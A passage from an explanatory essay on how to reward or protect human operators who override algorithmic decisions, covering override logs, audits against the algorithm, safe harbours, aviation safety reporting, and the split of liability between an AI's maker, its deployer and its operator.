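Under Cigna's scorecards and naviHealth's target, an employee who correctly overrode the software gained nothing. Lawyers, economists and regulators have suggested several ways to change that. Some proposals would judge operators by what they knew when they decided, and others would make the organisation pay for mistakes no matter who signed off on the decision. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on overrides, so most of the evidence comes from theory or from other fields, especially aviation.

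### Recording the reason before the result

An override log records the algorithm's advice, the operator's decision and the reason for it before anyone knows how the case will end. It gives operators some protection from outcome bias, because a reviewer can later see what the operator knew at the time. But Baron and Hershey's subjects showed the bias even when they knew everything the decision-maker had known, so a log will help most if someone rates the reason before learning the result.

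A good entry gives a fact that a reviewer can check, such as "His brother will drive him to court", rather than an impression like "Seemed unreliable", which could justify any override. The algorithm probably lacked the fact about the brother, and operators seem to override best when they have such information.

Operators can fill a log with stock phrases, as Kentucky's judges could by saying "flight risk", and AI can now write a plausible reason for any decision in seconds. A log that covers only overrides also makes it easier to agree with the algorithm than to override it, as North Carolina's rules make detention easier for magistrates. An organisation can avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where the operator agreed. If an entry takes two minutes, logging 100,000 decisions a year would take about 3,300 hours, and logging a random tenth about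 330. Operators could add an entry in any other case where they wanted protection.

System owners can keep a log too. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes American railway rules under which companies record hazards and their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. A hospital under such a rule might have to record that it expects radiologists to catch nine in ten of the AI's mistakes. If they caught only half, the record would suggest a fault in the hospital's planning as well as in the radiologists' work.

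### Scoring an operator against the algorithm

An audit compares the operator's decisions with what the algorithm would have done. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides data for such a comparison from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the PSA, the tool in the New Jersey lawsuit. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In 948 hearings the judge saw the tool's recommendation.

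| | Tool advised signature bond | Tool advised cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge set cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Judge and tool score the same wherever they agreed, so only the 232 disagreements separate them. Suppose that 40 of the 162 people released against the tool's advice missed court or committed a crime. (This number is invented.) The judge was then right about 122 of them and the tool about 40, a lead of 82 for the judge. Nobody knows how the other 70 would have behaved on a signature bond. If x of them would have gone wrong, the judge's overall lead is

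82 + x − (70 − x) = 12 + 2x

Since x is between 0 and 70, the lead is between 12 and 152, so the judge beat the tool whatever the missing outcomes were. If 60 of the 162 had gone wrong instead of 40, the lead would be between −28 and 112, and no one could tell from the audit whether the judge or the tool had done better.

The result also depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. If a bad release counts three times as much as a needless demand for bail, the lead in the first version ranges from −68 to 212. The organisation should set that weight before it sees the results. Otherwise it could choose one that favours the result it wants.

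Auditors also need to look at the agreements, although these don't affect the comparison between judge and tool. Some of the 543 releases that both favoured will have turned out badly, and the files may contain a warning that the judge missed. If an employer examined only disagreements, operators would learn to agree with the tool. An audit that counts only visible failures lets a judge improve the score by demanding bail from more people. Reporting the whole range of possible results exposes this, because each extra unknown outcome widens the range.

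Ben-Michael and colleagues got around the missing outcomes by letting chance decide whether the judge saw the tool's advice. In each group,

share of decisions that were wrong = 2R + B − W

R is the share of defendants who got a signature bond and went wrong, B is the share who got cash bail, and W is the share who would have gone wrong on a signature bond. The share of wrong decisions is R plus the share of needless demands for bail, which is B − (W − R). Nobody can observe W, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's share of wrong decisions from the other's. B was 25.2 per cent without the advice and 25.6 per cent with it.

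The Dane County tool's advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge on missed hearings and violent crime, and it tended to require bail from more people who would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues had found that most judges do worse than a tool, but they compared the two at equal release rates, whereas the Dane County tool was harsher than the judge. A court also needs to know whether a tool improves judges' decisions when they use it as advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may outperform judges without doing so.

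Few operators decide enough similar cases for an audit to separate their skill from luck, so audits are a better basis for training, or for deciding whether to keep a tool, than for individual bonuses.

### Protecting operators who explain themselves

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets conditions set in advance. For overrides, a law could bar employers and licensing bodies from punishing an operator over a bad result if the operator had recorded a specific, honest reason beforehand.

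The protection would matter most where only one kind of mistake puts the decision-maker at risk. Crootof and colleagues give the example of opioid prescriptions. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm's risk score before supplying controlled drugs. Appriss, the company behind the algorithm, says its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, and researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags cancer patients as people collecting drugs from several doctors. A doctor who turns such a patient away probably runs much less legal risk. A safe harbour would let the doctor prescribe after recording that two specialists were treating the same tumour.

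An operator can also have a good reason to override a system but not know an important effect of doing so. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* switched a fault-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. A safe harbour would shift attention from the captain's choice to whoever failed to explain what manual mode did.

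Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on overrides. It would probably encourage defensive paperwork, which favours people with good lawyers and templates. It also needs to apply equally to people who follow the algorithm and people who override it. The American Medical Association's proposed shield for doctors who use AI as intended, for example, could easily protect those who agree with the AI better than those who disagree.

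### What pilots get for reporting their mistakes

American aviation has protected people who report honest errors for half a century. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

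The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates and can punish pilots, so it asked NASA, which cannot, to collect reports. NASA removes the names and sends the reporter a receipt. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who broke a rule can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension if they reported the violation within ten days, did not commit it deliberately, and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The case must also involve no crime, accident or sign of incompetence. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

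The scheme has collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions at critical stages of a flight, and to renaming the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", which describes that pilot's job. These figures show that people use the scheme, but they don't measure how many lives it has saved. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable", for much the same reason that a correct override is hard to credit.

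The protection would transfer badly to overrides. It excludes deliberate acts, and an operator usually overrides on purpose. It also excludes accidents, so it would not cover an operator whose override ends in a death. Pilots often notice that they have strayed off course, while a judge who detains a harmless person sees no error to report. Pilots also share their passengers' danger, which gives them a reason to be careful that claims reviewers don't have.

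Reports also achieve little if the system owner ignores them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters there but did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in the official cause. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the board also heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because these made the facility look bad. The crash was not a test of NASA's scheme, because air traffic controllers have a separate protection programme, but a hospital could similarly collect override reports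 and fail to read them.

### Making the organisation pay whoever signed

Another approach holds the organisation that deployed the algorithm liable instead of the operator. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company should be responsible for its AI as it would be for an employee, since otherwise it could escape responsibility by replacing staff with software. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity to avoid honouring a discount the chatbot had promised, but it lost the case. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them.

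Neither case involved an employee who approved the output. *Humans Outside the Loop* comes closer to that situation, proposing to move liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) partly supports this, arguing that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons beyond the human's control. It calls for the law to assign responsibility according to how each arrangement works, to avoid scapegoating.

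If signatures did not affect liability, firms would have no legal reason to pay for them. But even if the insurer in the earlier example owed the full $3,000 for every error, it would pay only when someone claimed. If 5 per cent of the people it harmed claimed, which is the appeal rate Cigna expected, the average error would cost it $150, and ignoring errors would still be cheaper than preventing them. A firm could also reduce claims by making refusals hard to understand or appeals slow. Liability for deployers therefore works much better alongside audits that find the errors.

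Some useful tools might also disappear. Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries, which tests found to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. He would still welcome pressure on Google to improve them.

### Dividing the bill between maker and user

The organisation that uses an algorithm often did not build it. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how to divide liability between the two. Their maker is a monopolist who chooses how accurate the AI is and what to charge. The user could be a doctor with a private practice. The AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and the doctor can make an effort to learn whether treatment would benefit this patient. The doctor treats if the AI's prediction favours treatment, unless that effort reveals that treatment would be useless. When the AI favours treatment,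 the expected loss is

(1 − q) × (v + (1 − v)(1 − e)) × c

Here q is the AI's accuracy, v the chance that treatment would benefit someone who is ill, e the chance that the doctor's effort reveals whether it would, and c the harm from treating someone who is not ill. Suppose that q is 0.9, v is 0.5, e is 0.6 and c is $100,000. The expected loss is then $7,000, and raising e to 0.7 would save $500. A doctor who believed the AI was 95 per cent accurate would expect to save only $250, and one who also bore only half the liability would expect to save $125. (The model has no dollar figures; these are invented.)

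If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make them fully liable. They then put in the right amount of effort and pay more for a more accurate AI, so the maker invests the right amount in accuracy even though it owes no damages. If users overrate the AI, they put in too little effort, and the maker profits from their mistake. The maker invests too much in accuracy if users overrate the value of each improvement, and too little if they underrate it.

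Moving some liability to the maker can then help, but only under certain conditions, because users with less to lose also have less reason to think carefully. In one case it helps because a maker that had invested too much cuts back, which makes the AI less reliable and leads users to think harder.

*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022), an earlier version by the same economists, found that holding the maker fully liable removes any reason for the user to exercise judgement. It favoured a negligence rule, under which the maker pays only if the AI falls below a required standard of accuracy. The economists have since become more doubtful about that rule, because regulators may not know the right standard, courts may not be able to tell how much the maker invested, and a minimum standard cannot stop a maker from investing too much.

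The model's user buys the AI, thinks about the case and pays for mistakes, but in a hospital the management buys the AI and an employee, the operator, thinks about the case. Making the employee fully liable would leave the hospital with little reason to buy a better tool or allow more time per scan. The model fits better if the hospital is liable and has to find its own way to encourage the employee's effort. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that nobody can observe the user's effort, but a good override log would reveal some of it.

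The model covers only one of the two kinds of override, since its doctor can refuse a treatment the AI favours but can't give one it advises against. It also counts missed benefits among the losses split between the AI's maker and user. In practice, few patients can sue over a treatment they never knew would have helped, so liability pushes users further towards caution than the model suggests.

### Stating what the human is there to do

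Crootof and colleagues would first require someone to state the human's job. They found that lawmakers often add a person to automated decisions without deciding why. They list nine possible jobs, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, explaining decisions, showing respect to the people affected, slowing the system down and taking the blame. They disagree among themselves about how good algorithms are and take no position on when humans should take part.

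The powers a person needs depend on their job in the automated system. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs to understand the algorithm but not change its results. Someone who is there only to absorb liability only has to be present. Regulators could state the job themselves or make the designer state it. A designer who defended their answer well might get lighter oversight, while one who refused to answer or answered falsely could face a fine or a presumption of bad faith in court.

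Requiring system owners to declare why humans are involved would mainly change the owners' incentives. If Cigna had declared that its doctors were there to correct errors, the average of 1.2 seconds they spent on each claim would have contradicted it. If it had said they were there to satisfy state law, regulators could have asked whether that was enough.

Companies would probably describe almost every reviewer as an error corrector. Crootof and colleagues expect few companies to admit they want someone to blame, and note that professionals defending their jobs also like to claim they catch errors. A regulator could ask for a measurement that fits the role the company claims for its reviewers, such as the number of errors they found or how well they took over in surprise drills.

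The best evidence for the approach comes from railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, where regulators already design rules around what people can realistically do. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile where mistakes are less deadly.

### Whether protection makes operators careless

Victims have good reason to distrust rules that protect the people who harmed them. An operator who faces no penalty may become inattentive, as happens in Obidzinski and Oytana's model when the user's share of liability falls. A family whose relative died may also find that nobody is held responsible for the death.

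However, compensation need not depend on punishing the operator, because the organisation or its insurer can pay, as British law provides for people in self-driving cars. Protection can also be limited to careful operators, excluding anyone who recorded no reason for an override or invented one. The small study of judges facing re-election also suggests that fear of punishment does not reliably improve decisions.

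Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with redress, because operators report more honestly if nobody can use the report against them, but victims need to know what happened. Aviation largely avoids this conflict by excluding accidents from confidential reporting and sending reports about them, with names attached, to investigators. A hospital that did the same could not protect a radiologist whose patient was harmed. It could instead give patients the reason recorded at the time of the decision and keep later reports of mistakes confidential. Patients would then get compensation and an explanation but might not see the radiologist punished, which some would consider a real loss.
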